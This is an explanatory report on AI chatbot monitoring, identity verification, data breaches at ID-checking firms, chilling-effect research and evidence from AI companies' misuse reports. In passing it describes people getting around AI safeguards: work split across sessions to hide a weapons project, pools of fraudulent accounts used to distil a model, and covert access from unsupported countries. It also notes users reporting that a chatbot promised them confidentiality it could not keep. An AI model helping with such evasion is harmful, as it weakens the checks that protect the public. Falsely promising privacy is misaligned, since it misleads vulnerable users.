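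The test site's name caused separate alarm because it included "onyx", and ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had bought a surveillance product called Fivecast ONYX. Song said Persona's onyx was named after a Pokémon. The researchers found no reference to ICE or Fivecast in the code. Song also said that Persona had no federal contracts, which outsiders can check because such contracts are public.

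The researchers had listed Persona employees named in code comments, and some of those employees, including interns and new graduates, received violent threats. Celeste took the names down after Song asked.

#### The OpenAI watchlist service

The finding about OpenAI came from public logs of digital certificates, not from the exposed files. Websites use these certificates to prove that a connection is genuine, and issuers record them in the logs. Celeste found certificates for a Persona service named openai-watchlistdb, going back to November 2023. The service had renewed them every 60 to 90 days for 27 months, and it had its own server, separate from Persona's shared systems.

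The start date is about 17 months before OpenAI introduced ID checks for developers' organisations. Some readers suspected from the name that OpenAI was compiling a secret list of its users, and L33tz relayed the researchers' suspicion that the database might cover every user.

Song gave a more ordinary explanation. He said the service did watchlist screening, which meant comparing a person's name, date of birth and country with public sanctions and warning lists, such as those of the US Treasury. He said it kept none of the data it received, did not check for politicians and contained "no code references whatsoever to any biometric processing". He wrote that OpenAI had its own server because of the number of checks it ran. His explanation fits Persona's earlier case study, in which OpenAI chose sanctions screening over asking every user for an ID.

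He also denied that Persona sends any OpenAI data to FinCEN or FINTRAC, the American and Canadian financial-crime agencies. Financial institutions use their own credentials to file reports with these agencies, and Persona has none. Celeste called this denial the most important sentence in his reply, because the theory that ChatGPT users' data was going to them had spread widely.

The table separates what outsiders can establish from what depends on trusting Persona.

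| Subject | What outsiders can check | What rests on Persona's word |
|---|---|---|
| The exposed files | The code includes 269 kinds of check; copies still exist | The site held no customer data; no customer uses every check |
| openai-watchlistdb | Its name, its separate server and certificates since November 2023 | It compares only name, date of birth and country with public lists, and stores nothing |
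| Face recognition | The general software can compare faces with watchlists | OpenAI's watchlist service has no biometric code |
| Financial-crime agencies | The general software can file reports | No OpenAI data reaches FinCEN or FINTRAC through Persona |
| Federal work | Public contract records | The planned work concerns only the security of employees' accounts |
| Retention | Published terms and help pages | Deletion happens on time, and customers follow the three-year cap |

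Song answered in writing, knowing that Celeste would publish his answers, and signed a statement on company letterhead vouching for them. This makes a deliberate lie risky, but it doesn't let anyone inspect the service. As Celeste notes, a service that stores everything looks the same from outside as one that stores nothing. An independent audit of OpenAI's installation could show what it stores.

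Even if Song is right on every point, users still don't know how many of them were screened without realising it, or what OpenAI does with the results. Song wrote that businesses often run these checks on "unverified profiles", so a person may go through one without ever showing an ID. Persona's service returns possible matches to OpenAI, and the promise that Persona keeps nothing does not cover OpenAI's own records.

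#### Why almost all the matches are false

Song said that more than 99% of matches against watchlists and lists of politicians are false positives. Listed people are very rare and many others share their names, so even a fairly careful comparison finds mostly the wrong people. The share of all users wrongly matched is lower, since most people match nobody.

The errors are also concentrated in a few entries, with the worst 20 accounting for over 40% of false matches across all Persona's customers. Someone who has the same name as a person in one of these entries, and similar other details, may have to clear up the mistake again at every company that screens them. Song wrote that a bank blocks the person from opening an account until it has resolved the match.

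These figures cover all of Persona's customers, and OpenAI's could be better or worse. Song did not say how many ChatGPT users matched, or what OpenAI does about a match. Refusing service to users who match would shut out mostly innocent people. Checking each match properly would require more information about the user, most obviously an ID.

Persona sells a remedy of this kind to other customers. If a person's details match an entry, the software can compare their selfie with public photographs of the listed person and dismiss the match if the faces differ. Song said the feature runs only if the customer has switched it on, the person has consented, and the other details have matched. He argued that it "can never hurt", because it only clears people. It would help someone who keeps getting stopped because of their name. But to correct an error they didn't cause, that person has to hand over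 a face scan, which then also needs protecting.

#### Questions that went unanswered

The researchers had asked Persona 18 questions. By Celeste's count, Song answered six and partly answered three. The other nine asked:

- which federal agencies Persona hoped to work with;
- what makes the software mark a selfie as a "suspicious entity";
- what two experimental models do with selfies and IDs;
- whether Persona had assessed its compliance with Illinois's biometric privacy law;
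- why the code blocked Ukraine alongside countries under sanctions;
- whether users knew that the software could compare their faces with politicians';
- who approved a liveness test that can recommend automatic rejection, and how often it is wrong;
- why software for the US government included reports to a Canadian agency;
- whether government assessors had reviewed a comment suggesting that encryption keys depended on obfuscation, meaning code made deliberately hard to read.

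Song explained how long customers may keep data about people they reject after screening, but not whether the police can get it. He also did not say what personal data Persona's built-in AI assistant can see, or whether users learn about all the checks they go through. Persona said in late February that it was still working on the remaining questions.

Celeste noticed that Song replied in detail about OpenAI's watchlist service but said much less about how Persona's main platform judges faces and documents. The main platform may matter more for ordinary users. If a liveness test wrongly rejects a Claude user who is appealing a flag, that user could lose the appeal for reasons that nobody outside Persona can examine.

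### The Discord breach of September 2025

The clearest case of stolen age-check documents comes from Discord, a messaging platform. In September 2025, attackers got into a system that handled its customer support and may have stolen photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The users had sent the photos to challenge decisions about their age. Adults whom ChatGPT or Claude mistakes for teenagers may have to do the same.

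The images leaked through Discord's customer support system, which would still have held them even if the regular age checks had deleted every document on schedule. People who have failed an automated check are likely to send whatever support staff ask for, often in a hurry to get their accounts back. Mistakes by the age check therefore added to the documents that the attackers found.

In a statement quoted in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026), Discord said the breach had happened at 5CA, its outside support contractor, and not at Discord itself. It said the breach affected only people who had contacted its support or safety teams. Some of them also had their IP addresses and limited billing details exposed.

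5CA rejected this account. It said that the incident had happened outside its systems, that it had not handled government IDs for Discord, and that human error might have played a part. These statements are hard to reconcile with Discord's, and the public evidence doesn't show which company is right. A user whose licence was stolen could reasonably hold Discord responsible, since they had sent it to Discord and Discord had chosen how to run its support desk.

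The size of the theft is also in dispute. The attackers claimed to have more than two million ID photos and data on 5.5 million users. Discord said these numbers were false and part of an attempt to extort money. Attackers seeking a ransom have a reason to exaggerate, and a company facing angry users has a reason to prefer a low count. Discord's figure is the better one to use because the company had access to its own records, but no outsider has confirmed it.

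AI companies have the same weak point. OpenAI's service providers can access user content to answer support requests, and Anthropic invites people who can't complete verification to contact it through a form. If a user attaches a photo of their passport to a support message, that copy may remain after Persona has deleted the original, and neither company's promises about Persona would cover it. A company could reduce the risk by refusing ID images in support messages and sending people back to the verification system.

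Discord's later trial of Persona shows how unclear promises about deletion can be. In February 2026, Discord told users that its vendors deleted IDs quickly, "in most cases, immediately after age confirmation". An archived help page for British users in the trial allowed Persona to store their information for up to seven days. Song told Gioino that Persona had deleted it immediately. All three statements could be true, but users could not tell from them how long their own ID would be kept. Discord and Persona ended the trial after less than a month.

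### Breaches at identity-checking firms

Companies that specialise in checking IDs have had breaches too. Techdirt's *Yet Another ID Verification Service Breached* (June 2024) covered a firm that had exposed private information collected for Uber, TikTok and others. A much larger breach followed in 2026 at IDScan, a Louisiana company whose scanners read customers' IDs at bars, car rental desks, cannabis shops and gun stores.

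The journalist Brian Krebs reported on 1 September 2026 that a criminal marketplace called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. He found his own licence among them, then traced the images to IDScan with the help of friends and relatives whose licences were also on sale. Smalley (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* that Nexus also offered 10 million identity cards, over three million travel documents and at least 579,000 medical cards. The FBI opened an inquiry, and within a week IDScan faced four proposed class actions, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach*.

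Some of the stolen files were more useful to criminals than ordinary photographs. Krebs's record included infrared and ultraviolet scans, which capture security features that are normally invisible. Experts told him that forgers could use such images to make licences that pass automated checks. A breach at one identity-checking firm could make other firms' checks less reliable, including those that AI companies use to keep banned users out.

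*IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that IDScan estimated in a filing with Illinois's attorney general that 13 to 15 million people were affected. That is far lower than the sellers' claim, and repeat scans of the same customers may explain part of the gap. But IDScan called its estimate preliminary, did not explain how it had reached it, and admitted that it had not seen all the stolen data. Even this lower estimate is about 200 times Discord's.

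The company had kept far more than it needed to decide whether someone could enter a bar. Its default for new customers is "to retain all records in our secure cloud", according to company documentation quoted in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026). Customers on the cheapest plan could not change this setting and had to buy a more expensive plan to get automatic deletion.

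Song has argued that Persona has no interest in holding people's data, because "the liability is too great and the fines are too high". IDScan faced similar liability but still made storage the default and charged extra for deletion. Persona's default is much better for users, though a customer can override it.

IDScan's case also complicates the formula for records at risk. The formula describes a thief who copies everything in one go, but intruders had access to IDScan's systems from early April to 2 September 2026, by the company's account, and Krebs concluded that they were taking new scans as they arrived. If a thief stays, the number becomes:

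records taken = checks per day × (days kept + days the thief has access)

Over the 154 days from 1 April to 2 September, a company that runs 10,000 checks a day and deletes records after seven days would lose about 1.6 million records to such a thief, compared with 70,000 in a single raid. A company that keeps records for three years would lose about 12.5 million. Deleting after seven days still prevents most of the loss, but the three-year company loses only about eight times as many records, compared with roughly 156 times as many in a single raid. Fast deletion works best when the company also notices intruders quickly, and IDScan learned of its breach only around the day Krebs published his report.

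Craig Keefner, an analyst who tracks the makers of ID scanners, told Krebs that the problem is much wider than one badly run company. In his view, the industry treats a scan as "a record to be archived" when it only needs the image long enough to answer yes or no. His group found that ten of the 26 vendors it examined in September 2026 published nothing about how long they keep ID images, so customers would have to take those vendors' practices on trust. The vendors mostly serve shops and check-in desks, so the count doesn't apply directly to online checks.

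On 23 November 2026, six members of Congress from both parties wrote to Persona, IDScan and three other identity-checking firms to ask how they secure, share and retain data. They urged the firms to collect and store less data and to look for weaknesses before attackers find them (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). The letter did not accuse Persona of a breach. A full reply could tell Claude users the retention period, which Anthropic has not published.

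## Does being monitored change what people ask?

Monitoring can have a chilling effect, which harms even people who give the provider no data, because they decide not to ask their questions. Unasked questions don't appear in the provider's logs, so researchers have to look for the effect indirectly, by changing how closely watched people feel or by studying what people did after news of surveillance broke.

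### How monitoring could lead to silence

Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) set out the usual explanation in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*. "Dataveillance" is their term for the automated, continuous collection and analysis of the data people leave online. When people become aware of it, perhaps through a news report, they feel watched and hold back from lawful acts in case the data is one day used against them.

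If this is right, monitoring that nobody notices cannot deter anyone from asking something, however thorough it is. People who wrongly believe the police read every chat may hold back just as much as if it were true. What users have heard about a company's referral policy may therefore affect them more than the policy itself.

Monitoring can have a chilling effect by leading users to drop questions, but not all caution is a chilling effect. A user who deletes their employer's name from a prompt, for example, still gets an answer. Discouraging someone from planning a murder isn't a chilling effect either, because monitoring is meant to do that. Some people instead speak more freely when they feel their freedom to do so is threatened, which psychologists call reactance.

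### A six-week experiment in Switzerland

Festic and colleagues tested the explanation on 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, a sample representative by age, gender and education. In September and October 2023, participants received 19 prompts, one every three days, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. The study randomized whether each prompt mentioned surveillance, with a 70% probability that it did. For example, one article without surveillance covered a new abortion ban in some US states. The surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that someone could use the data in connection with the ban. Participants thought the study was about online news.

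After each article, participants said how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the topic online. They also said whether they felt comfortable searching for information about it and, if so, pasted in a link they had found. For some topics, they could answer a personal question or decline. The researchers compared each person's responses after surveillance articles with their responses after ordinary ones.

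| Activity | Effect of a surveillance article on the same person | Were people who saw more of these articles less comfortable overall? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion | Comfort fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale | No significant difference |
| Searching for information | Odds of being comfortable fell by 13% | Yes |
| Disclosing personal information | Odds of being comfortable fell by 23% | No significant difference |

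A surveillance article would lower a person's chance of being comfortable from 50% to about 47% for searching and 44% for disclosing. These effects are small. Women's average comfort with sharing opinions was 0.36 points below men's, a gap about twice the effect of a surveillance article. The articles did not clearly affect women more than men, or one age group more than another.

The last column suggests that the reaction was mostly temporary, but the evidence is weak. Every participant had the same 70% chance of seeing a surveillance article each time, so most people saw a similar number, typically about 13 of the 19. No group saw zero surveillance articles, so the experiment could easily have missed a lasting effect.

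The results also only partly fit the proposed mechanism. The surveillance articles raised participants' general sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, about a quarter of the fall in comfort with sharing opinions. If feeling watched were the only cause, we might expect a larger rise. Perhaps the articles worked partly by making a particular topic seem risky. Participants also already felt fairly closely watched after reading ordinary articles, scoring 3.69 out of 5, so the experiment measured the effect of a further reminder of surveillance, not of surveillance as a whole.

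The study mainly measured comfort, and it did not involve chatbots. In follow-up discussions with 33 participants, some said they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university running it. The experiment may therefore understate the effect, though this relies on people's own accounts of their behavior.

### After the Snowden revelations

In June 2013, the former contractor Edward Snowden exposed mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The news reached millions of people at once, so researchers could compare their behaviour before and after.

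Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. Average views fell by about 19%, from 2.78 million a month before the revelations to 2.25 million after them. But an average can mistake a long decline for a sudden reaction, so Penney also fitted a model to 32 months of data:

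views in a month = starting level + (trend × months since the start) + jump after June 2013 + (change in trend × months since June 2013) + error

The jump measures the immediate reaction, and the change in trend shows whether that reaction faded or grew. With all 48 articles included, the estimated immediate drop was 995,085 views, about a third of May's total, with no significant change in trend. When Penney left out the article on Hamas, the drop was 693,617 views, about 24%, and the trend reversed from growth of 41,421 views a month to a decline of 26,092 a month.

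Penney had a good reason to exclude the Hamas article. Wars in Gaza increased its traffic in November 2012 and July 2014, and the second spike came just before the end of the data, where it could hide a decline. Still, the evidence for a lasting chill depends on excluding the article, while the immediate drop appears either way. Penney compared the results with traffic to other kinds of article, but he had no true control group because the revelations could affect any reader. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, which would exaggerate the drop.

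Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar but smaller change in Google searches across 41 countries. Searches for terms people thought might get them into trouble fell by about 5%, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. Searches for merely embarrassing terms also fell, which suggests people were worried about more than the security services.

In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker conceded that there were many reasons to expect the surveillance news to have no effect, one being that it might interest few people. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* supports that explanation. It followed US web users from May 2013 to January 2014 and found only a limited, short-lived reaction. The share of Bing users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the week after the first reports, while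 the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 points on the day Prince George was born that July. Tor, a system that hides a user's location and browsing, gained at most about 15,000 American users in the first six weeks after the reports.

This result is compatible with Penney's because the two studies measured different things. A person can stop reading about dirty bombs without searching for "privacy" or installing Tor. Avoiding a topic may be the more common response, since it takes less effort than learning to use a privacy tool.

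Other studies listed by Festic and colleagues found little direct chilling effect on speech. A study of seven million Facebook comments found no sign that people wrote fewer or milder ones after Germany passed a law against online hate speech. A survey of 504 people in Hong Kong found that the national security law had no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by guarding their privacy, and they became more politically active.

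### What is known about chatbot users

Chatbot researchers have mostly asked people about their attitudes. In the survey experiment *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Sarah Tran and colleagues questioned 300 American ChatGPT users. Most considered their conversations sensitive, and on average they doubted that those conversations would stay private. Even so, 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 13% legal matters.

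In the experimental part, each person judged 30 invented cases of their ChatGPT conversations being shared. The cases varied at random in who received the data, for what purpose and under what safeguards. People found sharing more acceptable if they had consented, or if someone had anonymised the conversations or removed identifying details. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a government agency, or whether the purpose was fighting terrorism or personalising advertisements. A provider therefore can't assume users will accept monitoring more readily because it is for safety. The experiment measured only what people found appropriate, so it doesn't show whether they would stop asking questions.

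*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying behaviour. The researchers surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared an account for ChatGPT or another AI service, and interviewed 36 people about the practice. Users of a shared account can often read each other's chats, and participants adjusted what they did because of this. Their observers were partners, friends or colleagues whose opinions might matter to them every day, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI is a stranger who can ban the user or call the police. It is hard to say which would inhibit people more. The researchers also recruited partly through their own contacts, so the sample does not represent Korean users in general.

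In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, computer scientist Koustuv Saha (2025) warns that chatbot users may become guarded if they know they are being monitored, but he doesn't report testing this. In earlier research, he found that some people posted less often and expressed fewer emotions once they knew someone was monitoring their social media use.

No experiment appears to have tested whether chatbot users ask different things after being told about police referrals or required to show ID. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence that referrals could silence users "analogical", because it comes from research on government surveillance. The paper leaves it to future surveys to test whether people who know about referrals seek less help.

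NSA surveillance is an imperfect analogy for chatbot monitoring. The NSA's programmes were secret and vast, while OpenAI refers only a few hundred cases every three months, so a typical user has less to fear. But chatbot users write far more than a search term, and a referral can lead to an arrest within days.

### Why do people keep confiding in chatbots?

People may keep disclosing information despite monitoring because they think the risk is small and the help is worth it. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), fifteen participants felt comfortable or neutral about asking a chatbot about reproductive health, largely because they didn't see the subject as especially sensitive. One said that the data would only show "a normal human being asking about sexual and reproductive health". But nine participants in the same small group worried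 about government access to such conversations, including those about abortion.

The other explanation is that people don't know how much monitoring there is. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 chatbot users in the UK and found that only 7% had opted out of having their data used for training. Many misunderstood what opting out or deleting data does, and believed that a model could unlearn their information afterwards. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 users in the US and found that they seldom read privacy policies. They were very reluctant to share Social Security and credit card numbers but more willing to share information about relationships. Withholding the numbers is a sensible defence against fraud, but it does little against a reviewer or a court, who would be more interested in what people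 say about their lives.

Chatbots can add to the confusion. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of users with mental health problems, some respondents reported that a chatbot had promised them confidentiality. A chat isn't confidential if the provider's software scans it and the provider's staff can read it.

People sometimes change their behaviour when they learn more about what they are disclosing. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) tested an interface panel that drew users' attention to private information in their prompts. Seven participants said the study had made them think more about privacy and become more cautious. One said it had "opened my eyes to how much data I was feeding the chatbots". But they described removing or faking personal details,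 not abandoning their questions. If most people reacted this way to learning about monitoring, they would lose much less than a chilling effect implies.

Ignorance can't fully explain why people confide in AI systems either, because Tran's participants suspected that their chats were not private and confided anyway. Malki and colleagues found another possible reason, which they call privacy cynicism. Some people feel that protecting their data is too complicated or pointless, so they stop trying. A provider can't tell from its logs whether users have given up in this way or don't mind being monitored.

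Many users probably vaguely suspect that they are monitored but know few of the details. They may not know that a flag can extend storage for years, or that a company can report them without a warrant. If so, their openness now is weak evidence of how they would behave after more arrests make the news.

Continued disclosure is also weak evidence of how much people withhold. The finding that 47% discuss health with ChatGPT doesn't show how many would do so without monitoring. Someone who asks about back pain but leaves out a drug problem would still count as discussing health.

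The risk of frightening users is not in itself a reason for companies to withhold information about monitoring. In an experiment with 500 mostly female Austrian students, included in a review by Festic and colleagues, teaching people about data collection did not significantly change their behaviour. Cheon and colleagues argue that specific reporting rules might even reduce the chilling effect, because users could see that most dark thoughts would not lead to a report. They found that none of the public documents from six American AI companies stated exactly which facts lead to a referral or promised to tell users after reporting them. Users who can't tell what would be reported may avoid more questions than they need to.

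### Who would lose most?

An average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. The most worrying case is someone with suicidal thoughts who stops talking to the only listener they have. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, the figure Saha gives for late 2025, that is 1.2 million people a week. If monitoring stopped one in a hundred of them from speaking up, it would affect 12,000 people a week.

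Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had thought about suicide in the past year. The most common reason for choosing a chatbot, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. But 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One person worried that if she went into hospital, nobody could look after her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease.

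The researchers also asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot might respond to a message about suicide. From the rankings, they calculated how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handover to a human over continued conversation with the chatbot. The score averaged +1.30 for people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 for those who had them and +0.07 for those with two or more signs of high risk. The people most likely to trigger an intervention thus had the weakest preference for one. This gives them more reason than other users to stop talking to the chatbot if they expect an intervention, though it doesn't prove that they would.

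OpenAI does not refer self-harm cases to the police, but a person in crisis may only have heard that the company reports users to the police. Cheon and colleagues found that the documents of the other five companies they examined did not rule out police referrals for self-harm. They also cite research showing that fear of forced intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts even from clinicians.

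Silence could also lead to deaths, a risk the usual privacy argument leaves out. If someone stops mentioning suicide, the chatbot can't suggest a helpline or encourage them to call a friend. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbot had suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted, though the study can't show that the suggestion caused the contact.

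For victims of domestic abuse, the danger may come from someone at home. Song and colleagues cite research on survivors who created secret email or social media accounts to stay in touch with people who supported them. A shared chatbot account could expose a plan to leave. A victim who is willing to ask from a separate account may face an ID check, which could shut them out if an abusive partner is holding their passport.

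Security researchers often have to ask the questions an attacker would ask. Some may avoid a legitimate question about malicious software because they fear being wrongly flagged and losing an account they need for work. Approved programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak Access reduce this risk for researchers who are willing to identify themselves. Those who aren't may switch to a model they run on their own computers, which is less convenient and perhaps not as good, and the provider can then no longer see their work.

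The problem is worse for dissidents, because their government may treat lawful criticism as a crime. One participant in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) feared "being reported because I expressed some political dissatisfaction". Festic and colleagues cite a survey of 484 Turkish users of the social network X in which people who felt more watched by the state were less willing to speak out. Festic and colleagues warn that their own results come from a democracy and may not apply elsewhere. A small average effect measured in Switzerland could badly understate how much monitoring deters people in a repressive country.

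### What a decisive experiment would look like

A provider could test whether monitoring changes what people ask by randomly assigning accounts to groups and recording their questions. One group would see only the existing privacy policy. Three others would each see a different short, accurate notice, saying that software scans chats, that staff may read flagged chats, or that the company may report threats to the police. A fifth group would have to verify their identity. Comparing the groups would show which measures deter people, which surveys of general privacy concern cannot do.

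The main outcome would be the share of users who ask lawful but sensitive questions, such as those about abortion, addiction or suicidal feelings. Researchers would compare it with the share who ask about cooking or spreadsheets, because a monitoring notice that only annoyed people would reduce both. They would also need to distinguish users who drop a subject from those who still ask but leave out their names, and follow everyone for several months to see whether the effect fades.

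Measuring whether monitoring changes what people ask requires a very large sample. Suppose that 5% of users normally raise a given sensitive subject in a month, and that a monitoring notice cuts this to 4.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 28,000 users in each group. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could easily reach that number, but surveys of 200 or 300 people are too small.

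The researchers would also have to survey a sample of users about where they went for help, because the provider's logs would not show whether users who disappeared had taken their questions to another chatbot or asked nobody. Those who asked nobody may have lost a great deal, far more than those who switched chatbots. The researchers could present the survey as research on everyday information needs, without mentioning monitoring, much as Festic and colleagues presented their study as research on news.

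Ethics would limit the design because a blunt notice about the police could frighten a suicidal person into silence, which is the harm under study. Researchers could begin with consenting volunteers, offer other sources of help and stop early if people withdrew from conversations about suicide. They could also test wording on a small scale. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) offers a model. It introduced a chatbot as either a "Familiar" or an impermanent "Stranger" before asking people factual or emotional questions.

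Outsiders could run a weaker test without a provider's help. Zaman and Garimella have shown that more than a thousand people will donate complete ChatGPT histories. With enough histories covering August 2025, when OpenAI announced its referral policy, researchers could use Penney's method to look for a sudden drop in sensitive questions. They could do the same for Claude around April 2026, when Anthropic introduced identity checks. People who donate their chats are probably less worried about privacy than most, so a drop among them would be strong evidence of a chilling effect, but finding no drop would not rule one out.

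## How much safety do monitoring and identity checks provide?

Losing some lawful questions might be acceptable if monitoring and identity checks prevented enough harm. AI companies have published many examples of the misuse they find, but far less evidence of what would have happened if they hadn't found it.

### The case for watching and checking

In April 2026, a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and that no single exchange revealed the deception. Recognising the scheme required looking at many conversations and accounts together.

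Other users hide their purpose deliberately. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the work across sessions so that no single session showed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. A procurement manager in Moscow asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request looked mundane, but together they showed an effort to get around European trade controls. These cases are the best argument for keeping conversations for a while.

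Identity checks also make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. Anthropic says that people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to train its models on Claude's answers. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. If every account had required a different passport and a matching live face, replacing 5,000 accounts would have been slow and expensive.

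Verification can also let a company offer some users abilities that it would otherwise have to give to everyone or to nobody. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic had designed its biological classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons, so the classifier allowed most of this work. A stricter classifier would have blocked the painkiller research too. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

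Knowing who was asking did affect one investigation. In May 2026, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help vaccine developers. Anthropic investigated further partly because the application placed the work at a military research institute, and it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

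But a person's credentials may not be enough to judge the risk of their work. Another researcher, who spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude, seemed to work at a credible institution. Checking their employer would probably have confirmed that they were a real scientist, without showing whether the research was safe or what others might do with it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic gave up sales to improve them, so it presumably believes that good classifiers prevent real harm.

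### Operations found and accounts banned

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The company found that most were using AI to speed up familiar methods, and that its models had not given them new ways to attack.

Some of the clearest examples of possible benefit involve fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men through advertisements for a fake dating service. OpenAI estimated that the scam was defrauding hundreds of people a month. If banning the accounts had stopped it for even a week, dozens of people might have kept their money. But OpenAI's evidence came mainly from what the scammers typed, and it could not verify how much they took. The report also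 doesn't show how long the scammers needed to find another chatbot or go back to writing the messages themselves.

The benefit is harder to see in cases of covert propaganda. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of probably Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts about data centres and tariffs. Most of the posts that OpenAI found attracted little or no attention. A Russian campaign built around a supposed expert community in Israel also seems to have reached fairly small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Removing accounts that few people read can't have prevented much harm, unless those accounts would later have found an audience.

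A more successful Russian operation came to light in October. OpenAI rated it Category 5 on a scale of how far such campaigns spread, the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, but used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The ban may therefore have inconvenienced the operators without stopping the campaign. OpenAI also passed information on the case to the authorities, which may have been more useful.

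Anthropic's report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, including espionage, data theft, fraud, weapons development and biological research. The company says it banned the accounts and, where appropriate, shared its findings with authorities and other companies. It does not say how many cases it passed on. Anthropic cites a Google threat report on attempts to copy AI models' abilities as evidence that other companies face the same problem.

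Some of the thefts succeeded before Anthropic acted. Criminals linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another case, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Reviewing a flag a day later can't stop a theft that fast, but it can protect later victims. Anthropic also worked with victims to limit the damage, which it could not have done without knowing about the attacks.

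Companies can also learn of such operations from outside sources, without monitoring everyone. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead that exposed another Cambodian scam, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. Neither company says what share of its cases started with an outside tip. Investigators following a tip still need some records, but they don't need to have scanned every other user's chats.

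#### Why a count of bans is not a measure of safety

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from 690,000 reported a year earlier. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or stricter rules. The definitions may also have changed, since the newer page mentions breaches of the company's terms and use from unsupported countries, while the older one mentions only its usage policy.

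Ban totals are also counts of accounts, and one operation can use thousands of them. A company that repeatedly bans the same group will therefore report a higher total than one that keeps the group out. Serious cases are a tiny part of the total. When Anthropic studied malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, it had enough detail to assess 832 banned accounts.

The same figures show that users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals, compared with 3% a year earlier. The true number of mistaken bans could be much higher, because some people give up without appealing. But dividing 42,000 by 11.4 million would not give a reliable error rate, because operators of fake accounts have less reason to appeal than ordinary customers.

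Reports of child sexual abuse material are better evidence, because the images themselves are illegal. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the same half-year. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. These may matter most, since the abuse could still be going on. But the number of reports does not show how many led the police to a child or an abuser.

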